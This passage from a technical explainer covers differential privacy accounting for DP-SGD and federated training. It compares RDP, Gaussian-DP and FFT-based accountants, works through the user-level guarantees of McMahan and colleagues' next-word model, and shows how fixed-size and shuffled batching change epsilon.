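*Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) attributes part of the gap between RDP and numerical accountants to this conversion. In one comparison, the numerical accountant gave a smaller ε for a run whose σ fell from 3.0 to 2.5 than the RDP accountant gave for a run with σ fixed at 3.0.

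### The run as a single normal comparison

The total loss of the run is close to normal, and a normally distributed loss has an exact formula for δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) builds a privacy definition on this idea. A procedure is μ-GDP if telling from its output whether a record was used is at least as hard as telling two normal distributions apart from one draw. The two distributions have standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. Hardness here covers both false alarms and misses. With μ = 0.254, for example, an attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate must miss at least Φ(1.645 − 0.254) ≈ 92% of the cases where the record was used.

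One Gaussian release on the full dataset is exactly (1/σ)-GDP, and T of them are exactly (√T/σ)-GDP. Random sampling breaks this exactness. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) gives a small example, with q = 1/2 and σ = 1, that does not match the normal comparison for any μ. Over many steps the match becomes close again, and Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived the limiting value for Poisson sampling:

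μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

μ is approximately the standard deviation of the total loss, which is √T times the standard deviation of the loss from a single step. For the MNIST run, μ ≈ 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.0645) ≈ 0.254.

The privacy curve, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, is then

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At ε = 0.94 the first term is Φ(−3.574) ≈ 1.755 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 2.56 × Φ(−3.828) ≈ 1.651 × 10⁻⁴. The difference is about 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, so δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to ε ≈ 0.94.

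This is Balle and Wang's formula for a single Gaussian release with σ = 1/μ ≈ 3.94. Such a release has an RDP of αμ²/2 = 0.0322α, the same straight line used in the hand calculation that gave ε ≈ 1.25. The drop from 1.25 to 0.94 therefore comes entirely from the conversion to ε.

Bu and colleagues applied the approximation to their own MNIST models, with q = 256/60,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For σ = 1.3 and 15 epochs, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.19 and the approximation gave 0.83. For σ = 0.7 and 45 epochs, they gave 7.10 and 5.07, respectively.

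### Where the normal approximation understates epsilon

A smaller ε is an improvement only if it is still an upper bound, and the central limit theorem approximation does not guarantee that. Bu and colleagues found the approximation very accurate in their settings. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2024) tested it with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ for up to 2,000 steps. They computed upper and lower bounds on the true ε that nearly coincided. The approximation gave an ε well below the true value, while the RDP accountant gave one well above it.

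The error comes from skewness in the bell-curve ratio r, which has a long upper tail but cannot fall below zero. Some of that skew remains in the sum of many steps, and δ depends on the far upper tail, where a normal curve is least accurate.

*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2025) reports ε for the same q and σ over 10,000 steps. The formula for μ gives 0.194 for these settings, which allows a direct comparison.

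| δ | ε from the normal approximation (calculation) | ε reported by Lebeda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.90 | 1.19 |

The approximation is about 9% too low at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 24% too low at δ = 10⁻⁷. A developer who reported 0.90 would overstate the training's privacy guarantee.

With σ = 4 the problem nearly disappears. The skewness of the total loss is roughly m/(v^1.5 · √T), where v = e^(1/σ²) − 1 and m = e^(3/σ²) − 3e^(1/σ²) + 2 are the second and third central moments of r. This is about 0.13 in the table's setting and only 0.008 in the MNIST run. A first-order correction for the skew shows how much ε changes:

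1. Keeping the third-moment term adds (Tq³m/6) · φ(x)(x − μ)/μ² to δ, where φ is the standard normal density and x = ε/μ − μ/2.
2. Here m ≈ 0.0127 and x ≈ 3.58, so the addition is about 7 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Near ε = 0.942, δ falls by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per unit of ε, so ε must rise by about 0.0045 to bring δ back to 10⁻⁵.

The result is ε ≈ 0.947, which is a close estimate of the exact value but still not a proven bound. A developer with a budget of ε = 1.26 could use the difference to train for nearly 7,000 more steps or to reduce σ from 4 to about 3.1 (calculated from the formula for μ).

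*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the saddle-point accountant, which makes the normal approximation safer by reweighting the loss distribution before applying the central limit theorem. The reweighting moves the part of the tail that matters for δ towards the centre, where a normal curve fits well. Gopi and colleagues note that the method also has error bounds.

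### Computing the loss distribution numerically

A numerical accountant does not assume any shape for the distribution of the total privacy loss. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) describes the procedure for DP-SGD.

The calculation uses two fixed distributions, P and Q, in place of the output distributions for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. P and Q form a dominating pair if, for every ε, their δ is at least as large as the δ for any two neighbouring datasets. For one step of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, when the record is removed, P is the mixture and Q is the pure noise, the same two densities of z used in the moments accountant. This pair dominates each step whatever happened earlier in training, so T independent copies dominate the whole run.

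The condition must also hold for negative ε, even though nobody reports a negative ε, because negative losses at some steps offset positive losses at others. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) points out that a pair that dominates only at the target ε gives no guarantee after composition.

**Discretising the loss.** The privacy loss distribution (PLD) is the distribution of the loss when the output comes from P. For this pair it has a closed form, since the loss is at most s exactly when

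z ≤ σ² ln((e^s − 1 + q)/q) + 1/2.

For the MNIST run and s = 0.01, the right-hand side is 16 × ln(2.005) + 0.5 ≈ 11.6. That is 2.9 standard deviations above zero, so about 0.18% of steps have a loss above 0.01. The accountant divides the range of losses into narrow cells of width h and stores one probability per cell.

Rounding each loss up to the next grid point keeps the bound valid but loosens it. With h = 10⁻⁴, rounding adds about 0.00005 per step on average, or 0.5 over 10,000 steps. This would give an ε of about 1.45, worse than the moments accountant's. The connect-the-dots method avoids most of this error. It computes the exact δ of one step at each grid value of ε and chooses cell probabilities that reproduce those δ values. The resulting curve lies slightly above the true one between grid points, so the bound stays valid.

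Gopi and colleagues instead shift the grid so that the discretised loss has the same mean as the original. The rounding errors of different steps then largely cancel. If each error is at most h, their sum over T steps exceeds h√(2T ln(2/η)) with probability at most η. For h = 10⁻⁴, T = 10,000 and η = 10⁻¹⁰, that limit is about 0.07, whereas errors that all had the same sign could add up to 1.

The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions. Convolving directly 10,000 times would be slow, so the accountant uses the Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. The accountant transforms the list of cell probabilities once, raises each entry of the result to the power T, and transforms back. With the fast Fourier transform, the work for n cells grows like n log n instead of n².

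**Reading off δ.** The output is a list of probabilities p(s) for the total loss s. The accountant sums over the cells above ε:

δ(ε) = Σ p(s) · (1 − e^(ε−s)).

This gives the whole privacy curve. To find ε for a chosen δ, Koskela and colleagues use Newton's method, which converged in all their experiments.

### How wrong the numbers can be

The grid covers a finite range of losses, and a range that is too short can make ε look smaller than it is. Koskela and colleagues computed δ at ε = 1 for a run with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5 and T = 10,000. They got 0.0422 with a grid from −2 to 2 and 0.0496009 with a grid from −4 to 4. Wider grids settled at 0.0496014, so the shortest grid missed 15% of δ. The normal approximation gives 0.0494 for this run (calculation), which is closer than the shortest grid's result but still understates δ.

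The Fourier transform treats the grid as a circle, so a total loss beyond the upper end reappears at the lower end and is counted as a harmless negative loss. A rigorous accountant bounds the probability of this wraparound and adds that bound to δ. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses Google's implementation with connect-the-dots and treats all truncated probability as infinite loss, so each ε it reports is an upper bound.

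Koskela and colleagues could only estimate their discretisation error, by halving the cell width and observing how much the answer changed. Gopi and colleagues proved a bound. For chosen tolerances ε_err and δ_err, the true curve satisfies

δ(ε) ≤ δ̃(ε − ε_err) + δ_err,

where δ̃ is the computed curve, and a matching inequality holds from below. The required cell width is h = ε_err/√((T/2) ln(12/δ_err)). For the MNIST run, with tolerances of 0.01 in ε and 10⁻⁸ in δ, this gives h ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The grid must reach a loss of about 3.4, so it needs roughly 220,000 cells (calculation). Because h shrinks only with √T, the cost also grows only with about √T, while the earlier analysis needed a width proportional to 1/T.

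*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses a simpler routine, running the accountant once with pessimistic rounding and once with optimistic rounding. It reports the pessimistic ε and uses the gap between the two results to measure how much of that ε comes from rounding.

Computer arithmetic sets a final limit. Double-precision numbers have a resolution of about 10⁻¹⁵, and small errors accumulate over thousands of cells. In tests by Gopi and colleagues, the bounds became meaningless below δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and their program accepts only δ values above 10⁻¹⁰. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) compares the PLD and RDP accountants for σ = 0.8 and 1,000 steps. At ε = 1, the PLD accountant gave δ ≤ 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, over 3,000 times smaller than the RDP accountant's 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 4, where the true δ is far smaller, the PLD bound was larger than the RDP bound, which the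 paper attributes to numerical instability. Both accountants give upper bounds, so a developer can run both and use the smaller result.

### The worst direction can change between rounds

Add/remove privacy requires two comparisons, one in each direction. In the remove direction, the output comes from the dataset with the record, and the loss measures how strongly the output indicates that the record is present. In the add direction, the output comes from the dataset without the record. For a single subsampled step, the remove direction needs the larger δ at every ε ≥ 0, so some accountants composed only that direction. Lebeda and colleagues show that this can produce an ε that is too small.

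Their example is a procedure that publishes one noisy bit. If every record in the batch is 0, it outputs 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. If the batch contains a 1, it swaps these probabilities. One dataset holds only zeros, and its neighbour has one more record, a 1, which joins the batch with probability 1/2.

Without the extra record, the output is 0 with probability 3/4. With it, the probability of a 0 is 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 1/2. After two rounds, the outcomes (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 without the record, and 1/4 each with it.

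At ε = ln(4/3), about 0.29, the two-round calculation is:

- Add direction: only (0,0) is more than 4/3 times as likely without the record. The required δ is 9/16 − 4/3 · 1/4 = 11/48.
- Remove direction: the outcomes other than (0,0) have total probability 3/4 with the record and 7/16 without it. The required δ is 3/4 − 4/3 · 7/16 = 1/6, or 8/48.

At ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), the order is reversed. The add direction gives δ = 9/16 − 2 · 1/4 = 1/16, and the remove direction gives δ = 1/4 − 2 · 1/16 = 1/8.

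| Rounds and ε | δ, remove direction | δ, add direction |
|---|---|---|
| One round, ln(4/3) (calculation) | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Two rounds, ln(4/3) | 1/6 | 11/48 |
| Two rounds, ln 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

An accountant that composed only the remove direction would give δ = 1/6 at ε = ln(4/3), but the correct value is 11/48. In the add direction, a 0 has a loss of ln(3/2) and occurs three times out of four, so two such losses in a row are common. In the remove direction, a 1 has a larger loss of ln 2, but half of all rounds produce a 0, whose negative loss cancels much of it.

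The fix is to compose each direction separately over all T rounds and take the larger δ at the end. Google's library does this. Taking the larger curve after one step and composing that is also safe but gives a looser bound.

For DP-SGD the precaution may be unnecessary. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that with Gaussian noise and Poisson sampling, the remove direction is worse for every σ, q and T and every ε ≥ 0. They searched a wide range of settings and found no counterexample, but they have not proved it. The RDP accountant does not depend on the conjecture, because Mironov and colleagues proved that the remove direction is worse for the moments of one step, and that result carries over to any number of steps.

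### What the libraries compute

Opacus uses the "prv" accountant by default, short for privacy loss random variable, Gopi and colleagues' term for the loss. A developer can select "rdp" or "gdp" instead. The "gdp" option uses the normal approximation, so its ε can be too small and should not serve as a guarantee.

Google's accounting library, dp_accounting, offers two accountants. Its *Privacy Accountant* page describes the PLD accountant as generally tight up to numerical precision but sometimes slow, and the RDP accountant as faster but not tight in general. JAX Privacy, a library for private training in Google's JAX framework, builds on dp_accounting. Its *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.accountants* sets a default grid spacing of 10⁻⁴ for PLDs and default RDP orders from 1.01 to 512.

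Numerical accountants usually give a tighter bound on ε than RDP accountants, but Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found an exception for fixed-size batches under replacement. In that setting, a numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that dominates at every ε, so it has to combine two different worst cases. An RDP accountant needs a pair that dominates only at a single order α, and that pair can be less pessimistic. For some values of σ, q and T, this advantage outweighs the loss from converting RDP to (ε, δ).

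Lebeda and colleagues recommend that papers disclose their accounting settings and that anyone comparing two models recompute both with the same accountant.

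## A next-word model, 2018: sampling clients instead of examples

The guarantee for the MNIST run protects a single image. With text, that unit is often too small, because one person may type thousands of sentences and repeat a password or a private nickname in many of them. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues changed the unit of privacy to everything one user contributes. Two datasets are neighbours if one contains all of a user's text and the other contains none of it. They had in mind a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard.

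An example-level guarantee also protects a person who contributed several examples, but it weakens quickly as the number of examples grows. Suppose training satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ for each example, and someone contributed 16 examples. Applying the inequality 16 times gives ε = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁸ × (1 + e + e² + … + e¹⁵) ≈ 0.05 (calculation), which is close to no guarantee. Google's keyboard team later chose user-level privacy because users can contribute many examples, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

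### One clipped update per person

The method builds on federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to the model. McMahan and colleagues call their private version DP-FedAvg, short for differentially private federated averaging. With N users, one round runs as follows:

1. The server selects each user independently with probability q.
2. Each selected user starts from the current model and trains it on their own text. The difference between the result and the starting model is the user's update.
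3. The user's program clips the whole update to a maximum length C.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by qN, the expected number of participants.
5. It adds normal noise to every coordinate of this average, with standard deviation s = σC/(qN), and applies the result to the model.

The moments accountant still applies because each step, once rescaled, is a step of DP-SGD with a user's update in place of an example's gradient. Multiplying the noisy average by qN/C gives a sum of vectors of length at most 1, plus noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Each user's vector is in the sum with probability q. The accountant's calculation is the same whether a vector summarises 1,600 words or one image.

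The training inside step 2 does not add to ε. Each selected user made 20 small training steps per round, but only the clipped total left the user's side, so each round counts as one release. McMahan and colleagues also tested a variant in which each user sends a single gradient per round, and it needed many more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With σ = 1 and an average of 5,000 users per round, ε rose from 3.81 after 3,000 rounds to 8.92 after 20,000.

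Step 4 uses a fixed divisor because dividing by the actual number of participants would let a new participant change both the sum and the divisor. The proven limit on one user's influence would then double, even with a minimum value for the divisor, and so would the noise needed for the same σ. The fixed divisor worked just as well in the experiments.

Clipping can apply to the whole update as one long vector or to each of its parts separately. The network had 11 parameter vectors, and for separate clipping the team limited the length of each one's update to C/√11. The squares of these limits add up to C², so the whole update still has length at most C. The round therefore still counts as one release, whereas the accounting for the MNIST models added privacy loss for every layer.

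### Reading the headline figure

The main experiment used public Reddit posts, grouped by author. The team removed authors with fewer than 1,600 words and cut each remaining author's text to 1,600 words, which left 763,430 users. The vocabulary of 10,000 words came from other text, because picking the most frequent words from the users' own posts would also have needed a private method. The main guarantee is ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹, for about 5,000 rounds with an average of 5,000 users per round.

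The results table lists s, the noise on the average, not the noise multiplier σ. Rearranging the formula in step 5 gives σ = s · qN/C. With s = 0.003, qN = 5,000 and C = 15, σ = 0.003 × 5,000/15 = 1.

With σ known, the accountant's exact sum for a whole-number order α = λ + 1 gives the log-moment of one round:

K(λ) = ln Σ (α choose k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to α.

The rest of the calculation is short:

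1. The sampling rate is q = 5,000/763,430 ≈ 0.00655.
2. At λ = 8, the sum is about 1.00327, so K(8) ≈ 0.00327.
3. Over 5,000 rounds this adds up to 16.35.
4. ln(1/δ) = ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.72.
5. ε = (16.35 + 20.72)/8 ≈ 4.63.

The table gives 4.634. The same calculation gives 4.64 at λ = 7 and 8.0 at λ = 9, where the last term of the sum suddenly becomes large. The shortcut formula with c from the MNIST run leaves out such terms and would give only 4.09 here. Mironov and colleagues list a related limit for the 2016 paper's closed formula. The formula holds only up to order 1 + σ² ln(1/(qσ)), which is about 6 in this run, but the best order is 9.

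The tighter conversion from moments to ε, which came later, lowers the result to about 4.2 (calculation, at α = 8).

### What the accuracy figure rests on

A network trained without noise or clipping predicted the next word correctly 17.62% of the time. The table gives an estimated accuracy of 17.49% for the setting with ε = 4.634. By the paper's count, the private run would need about 60 times as much computation as the baseline, because it processes 5,000 users per round, 50 times as many as the baseline, and runs for 4,980 rounds instead of 4,120.

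The team therefore trained a model with 100 users per round and the same noise on the average, s = 0.003. Its noise multiplier was only 0.003 × 100/15 = 0.02 (calculation), too small for any useful guarantee. They assumed that accuracy depends on s and C, and hardly at all on whether the average covers 100 users or 5,000. To check this, McMahan and colleagues trained one model with 100 users per round and another with 1,250, both with s = 0.012 and C = 15. The accuracy curves were almost identical. This is good evidence that accuracy stays about the same from 100 to 1,250 users, and it makes the same plausible for 5,000. The value of ε does not depend on this assumption.

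The table also includes rows for a population of 10⁸ users, far more than the dataset contains. Those rows have the same accuracy estimates, with only ε recomputed.

| Noise on the average, s | C | Users per round | σ (calculation) | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 10⁸ users | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 4.634 | 1.152 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 1.0 | 2.314 | 0.991 | 17.04% |
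| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 1.0 | 2.038 | 0.987 | 16.33% |

### Why a larger population lowers epsilon

If the population grows to 10⁸ users and each round still samples 5,000, σ and the noise on the average stay the same. Only the sampling rate changes, from 0.00655 to 0.00005. Over 5,000 rounds, a user takes part about 33 times on average in the smaller population and 0.25 times in the larger one.

The best λ is now 18. The log-moments of all 5,000 rounds add up to 0.004, so ε = (0.004 + 20.72)/18 ≈ 1.15 (calculation). Nearly all of this comes from the 20.72, which is ln(1/δ). A population 131 times larger makes the sampling rate 131 times smaller, but ε falls only by a factor of four because ln(1/δ) stays the same. The small differences between 0.987, 0.991 and 1.152 also come from this term, because with fewer users per round the accountant can divide it by λ = 21 instead of 18.

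Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, calculated the same effect for a Spanish next-word model trained on real phones. Each of the 2,000 rounds used 20,000 phones. The noise on the average was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and C was 0.8, so σ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 20,000/0.8 = 0.8 (calculation). The value of ε would be 9.86 for a population of 2 million phones, 5.36 for 4 million and 3.27 for 10 million. These values are hypothetical. The researchers claimed no ε for the model because they could not verify the population size or whether the phones were sampled at random.

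The total number of users is no help unless it lowers the sampling rate. McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for a range of settings, with δ = 1/N^1.1 in each case, and a selection shows this:

| Users, N | Users per round | σ | ε after 1 round | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
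| 10⁶ | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Sampling 100 users out of 10⁵ and sampling 1,000 out of 10⁶ both give q = 0.001. The larger population has the higher ε only because its δ is smaller.

### The expensive first round

With a million users and 1,000 per round, ε is 1.17 after the first round, and the next 9,999 rounds add only 0.22. The first round adds so much partly because q, a user's chance of taking part in a round, is far larger than δ. If q were below δ, one round could satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0, because δ would cover every case in which the user had any influence. Here q is 0.001 and δ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 4,000 times smaller, so ε has to cover most of the cases in which the user takes part.

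That does not by itself require an ε as large as 1.17. For a single round, the amplification lemma can be combined with Balle and Wang's exact formula for Gaussian noise:

1. A round in which the user is certain to take part can have δ₀ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷/0.001 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.
2. For σ = 1, the exact formula then gives ε₀ ≈ 3.55.
3. The lemma gives ε = ln(1 + 0.001 × (e^3.55 − 1)) ≈ 0.033.

The reported ε is about 35 times higher because of how the moments accountant converts moments to ε. In (T · K(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ, the term ln(1/δ) ≈ 15.2 is present even for a single round. Dividing by a large λ would make its contribution small, but the moments limit how large λ can be. The last term in the sum for K(λ) is q^α · e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)), where α = λ + 1, and it passes 1 near α = 1 + 2σ² ln(1/q), which is 14.8 here. The term is 0.003 at α = 14 and 4.0 at α = 15. The best choice is therefore α = 14, or λ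 = 13, which gives ε ≈ 15.2/13 = 1.17.

The fixed term of 15.20 also explains why later rounds seem to add almost nothing to ε. After 10,000 rounds the best λ is 12, where each round adds about 0.00015 to the total moment, so ε = (1.46 + 15.20)/12 ≈ 1.39. The total moment becomes comparable to the fixed term only after about 100,000 rounds, when ε reaches 2.44. From then on, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds the best λ is 4, and ε = (17.3 + 15.2)/4 ≈ 8.13. These calculated values match the table.

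McMahan and colleagues conclude that for large datasets, additional rounds add only minimal privacy loss. This is true of the reported bound, but the actual ε starts much lower and rises much more steeply. The normal approximation gives 0.57 after 10,000 rounds, which is probably somewhat too low, and about 7.0 after a million (calculated with μ = 0.131 and μ = 1.31). So ε grows at least seventeenfold over the first 10,000 rounds, while the table shows an increase of less than a fifth. The user is still better protected than the table indicates.

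Sampling 10,000 users per round gives a sampling rate of 0.01, so over a million rounds each user takes part about 10,000 times. The accountant's bound is lowest at λ = 1, the smallest value it tests. The log-moment is K(1) = ln(1 + q²(e − 1)) ≈ 0.0001718, so ε = 171.8 + 15.2 = 187. Allowing fractional λ would lower this to about 158 (calculation, from the formula with c = 85.9), but neither value is a useful guarantee.

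### A floor set by the software

When σ is 3, the first-round ε of 0.47 is almost entirely an artefact of capping λ at 32. McMahan and colleagues used the program of Abadi and colleagues, who had found λ up to 32 sufficient for their own runs. With that cap, the reported ε cannot fall below ln(1/δ)/32, even with infinite noise, when training would reveal nothing. For a million users, this lower limit is 15.2/32 ≈ 0.47, the value in the table.

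For σ = 1 the limit does no harm, because the moments grow too fast for any λ above about 14 to be useful. For σ = 3 the moments stay small until α is near 1 + 18 × 6.9 ≈ 125, so the accountant stops far too early. The effect lasts for thousands of rounds. After 10,000 rounds ε is still only 0.49, and the noise visibly affects the table's values only from about 100,000 rounds, where ε is 0.67.

The floor is ln(1/δ)/32, which is 0.36 for δ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.65 for δ = 10⁻⁹ (calculations). A reported ε close to this floor in an older paper is a reason to recompute it. The usage example in *gaussian moments*, a copy of the moments-accountant script, also sets the maximum to 32.

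Newer programs test higher orders. The default list in TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021) runs to α = 1,024, and the code uses the tighter conversion. For the first round with σ = 3, the best order on that list is 63, which gives

ε ≈ (15.20 − ln 63)/62 + ln(1 − 1/63) ≈ 0.178 − 0.016 ≈ 0.16 (calculation).

The next order on the list is 128, where the moments are already too large. The default orders in Meta's *Source code for opacus.accountants.rdp* stop at 63, so runs with a lot of noise still have a floor, though a lower one. Even 0.16 is far above the exact value. For a single round with σ = 3, the three-step calculation gives ε₀ ≈ 0.98 and therefore ε ≈ 0.0017.

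### Independent sampling, and keeping it secret

Every ε in the two tables is calculated on the assumption that the server selects users independently, with a known probability q. An error in the assumed population makes q wrong. In the calculation by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a team that believed it had 4 million phones but had only 2 million would report an ε of 5.36 instead of 9.86.

Other kinds of random participation can also strengthen privacy, but each needs its own analysis. Dong, Chen and Ozgur (2025), in *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification*, let each client join a fixed number of randomly chosen rounds. They find that this strengthens privacy about as much as independent sampling does, or more. Feldman and Shenfeld, in *Privacy Amplification by Random Allocation*, study a scheme that also uses a person's data in randomly chosen steps.

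The second assumption is secrecy of the sample, which means that anyone who sees the noisy updates or the finished model must not know who took part in which round. Ramaswamy and colleagues state this condition and make one exception, for the central server, which they trust. The owner of a participating phone can know that it took part, but with independent sampling, the owner can't infer from this whether anyone else did.

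The headline run's reported ε of 4.6 assumes that an attacker doesn't know which rounds a user took part in. A typical user takes part in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. If an attacker knows which ones, the sampling gives that user no protection, leaving only the noise in 33 Gaussian releases with σ = 1. Together, these releases are equivalent to a single comparison with μ = √33 ≈ 5.74, for which the exact formula gives ε ≈ 50 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (calculation). In a population of 10⁸, most users never take part, but someone known to have taken part once has an ε of about 6.2 instead of 1.15.

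If the operator of a server chooses the participants and receives their updates, the operator can see who was sampled, so the guarantee does not hold against them. In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) propose a design that hides the sample from the operator too. Each device decides at random whether to contribute, splits its update into shares that are meaningless on their own, and sends them over an anonymous connection to two or more servers. The servers can compute the sum without revealing who contributed, as long as they do not collude and the connection stays anonymous. For typical settings with large numbers of phones, Talwar and colleagues estimate that hiding the sample lowers ε from about 100 to about 1.

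## One noise setting, several ways of forming batches

Two training runs with the same noise, average batch size and number of steps can have very different values of ε if they form their batches differently. For example, Lebeda and colleagues computed ε under two kinds of sampling for the run used earlier to show the error of the normal approximation (σ = 0.8, q = 0.001, T = 10,000). Poisson sampling, which the calculations so far have assumed, includes each record independently, so batch sizes vary. Fixed-size sampling draws a fresh random subset of exactly qN records at every step.

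| δ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, fixed-size sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |

At δ = 10⁻⁶, one record can make an outcome about 2.6 times as likely under Poisson sampling and about 4 million times as likely under fixed-size sampling, ignoring the additive δ term. Even at δ = 10⁻⁴, fixed-size sampling has an ε about nine times that of Poisson sampling at δ = 10⁻⁷.

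### Why fixed-size batches need twice the noise

Under Poisson sampling, a record that joins a batch adds its clipped gradient to the sum without changing which other records are in the batch, so the sum changes by at most the clipping norm. In a fixed-size batch, a record can enter only by replacing another, and the sum changes by twice the clipping norm if both gradients have that norm and point in opposite directions.

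Lebeda and colleagues prove that this is the worst case, using a dataset in which every gradient is −1 and a neighbour with one extra record whose gradient is +1. A batch of b records sums to −b without the extra record and to −b + 2 with it. After subtracting −b, the two distributions for one step are

(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(2, σ²) and N(0, σ²).

Dividing both the shift and the noise by 2 gives the Poisson comparison, with a shift of 1 and noise σ/2. Fixed-size sampling with σ = 0.8 therefore has the same add/remove guarantee as Poisson sampling with σ = 0.4. A developer can account for a fixed-size run by entering half the actual noise multiplier into an ordinary Poisson accountant.

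Real gradients seldom line up like this, but differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, including this one.

### When the doubling matters most

Halving the noise roughly doubles ε when σ is large, and increases it by much more when σ is near 1. This follows from the normal approximation from the MNIST run, which summarises a Poisson run by μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). Fixed-size sampling replaces 1/σ² with 4/σ², which is equivalent to halving σ.

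| σ | e^(1/σ²) − 1, Poisson | e^(4/σ²) − 1, fixed size | Factor by which μ grows (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.284 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 53.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.77 | 517 | 11.7 |

For σ = 0.8, the approximation gives ε ≈ 0.81 under Poisson sampling and 12.9 under fixed-size sampling. Both are lower than the exact values, but the gap between them is about right. The MNIST run, with σ = 4, is much less sensitive to how batches are formed. Fixed-size batches would raise μ from 0.254 to 0.533 and ε from about 0.95 to about 2.1 (calculated at δ = 10⁻⁵).

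For a given ε and T, a high sampling rate q requires a large σ. When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the effect of the doubling is only a factor of about two. Lebeda and colleagues plotted the required noise for 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶. At high sampling rates, fixed-size sampling at ε = 10 needs about as much noise as Poisson sampling at ε = 5. At low rates, fixed-size sampling at ε = 10 needs more noise than Poisson sampling at ε = 1.

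When σ falls below a threshold, slightly under 1 for Poisson sampling and slightly under 2 for fixed-size sampling, the exponential grows so quickly that even a large cut in q allows only a small cut in σ. A developer who aims for ε = 1 in this region but uses the wrong accountant can end up with a true ε above 10.

### Shuffled batches

Most training code shuffles the dataset, cuts it into consecutive batches of equal size, and goes through them once per epoch. This is fast because the program can read the data in order and every batch has the same shape. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes how leading DP-SGD implementations often shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

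*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* tests whether that substitution is safe. Shuffling into equal batches requires a fixed number of records, so the usual add/remove comparison, which changes that number, cannot be used. The paper instead replaces the protected record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. This comparison, called zero-out adjacency, gives the same ε as add/remove for Poisson sampling.

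To show that ε is at least some value, it is enough to find one pair of neighbouring datasets and one set of outcomes that require it. The paper uses a pair much like the one for fixed-size sampling:

1. Every record except the last has gradient −1. The last has gradient +1 in one dataset and is blank in the other.
2. A batch of b records without the last one sums to −b. The batch that holds it sums to −b + 2 in the first dataset and to −b + 1 in the second.
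3. After adding b to every sum, all batches centre on 0 except one, which centres on 2 or on 1.
4. The chosen set of outcomes is "at least one noisy sum exceeds C". Its probability has a simple formula under both datasets, and a search over C gives the best lower bound.

The other records reveal which batch contains the protected record. Even when the protected record is blank, its batch differs from the others because the blank takes the place of a −1. Poisson sampling avoids this leak because whether the other records join a batch doesn't depend on whether the protected record does.

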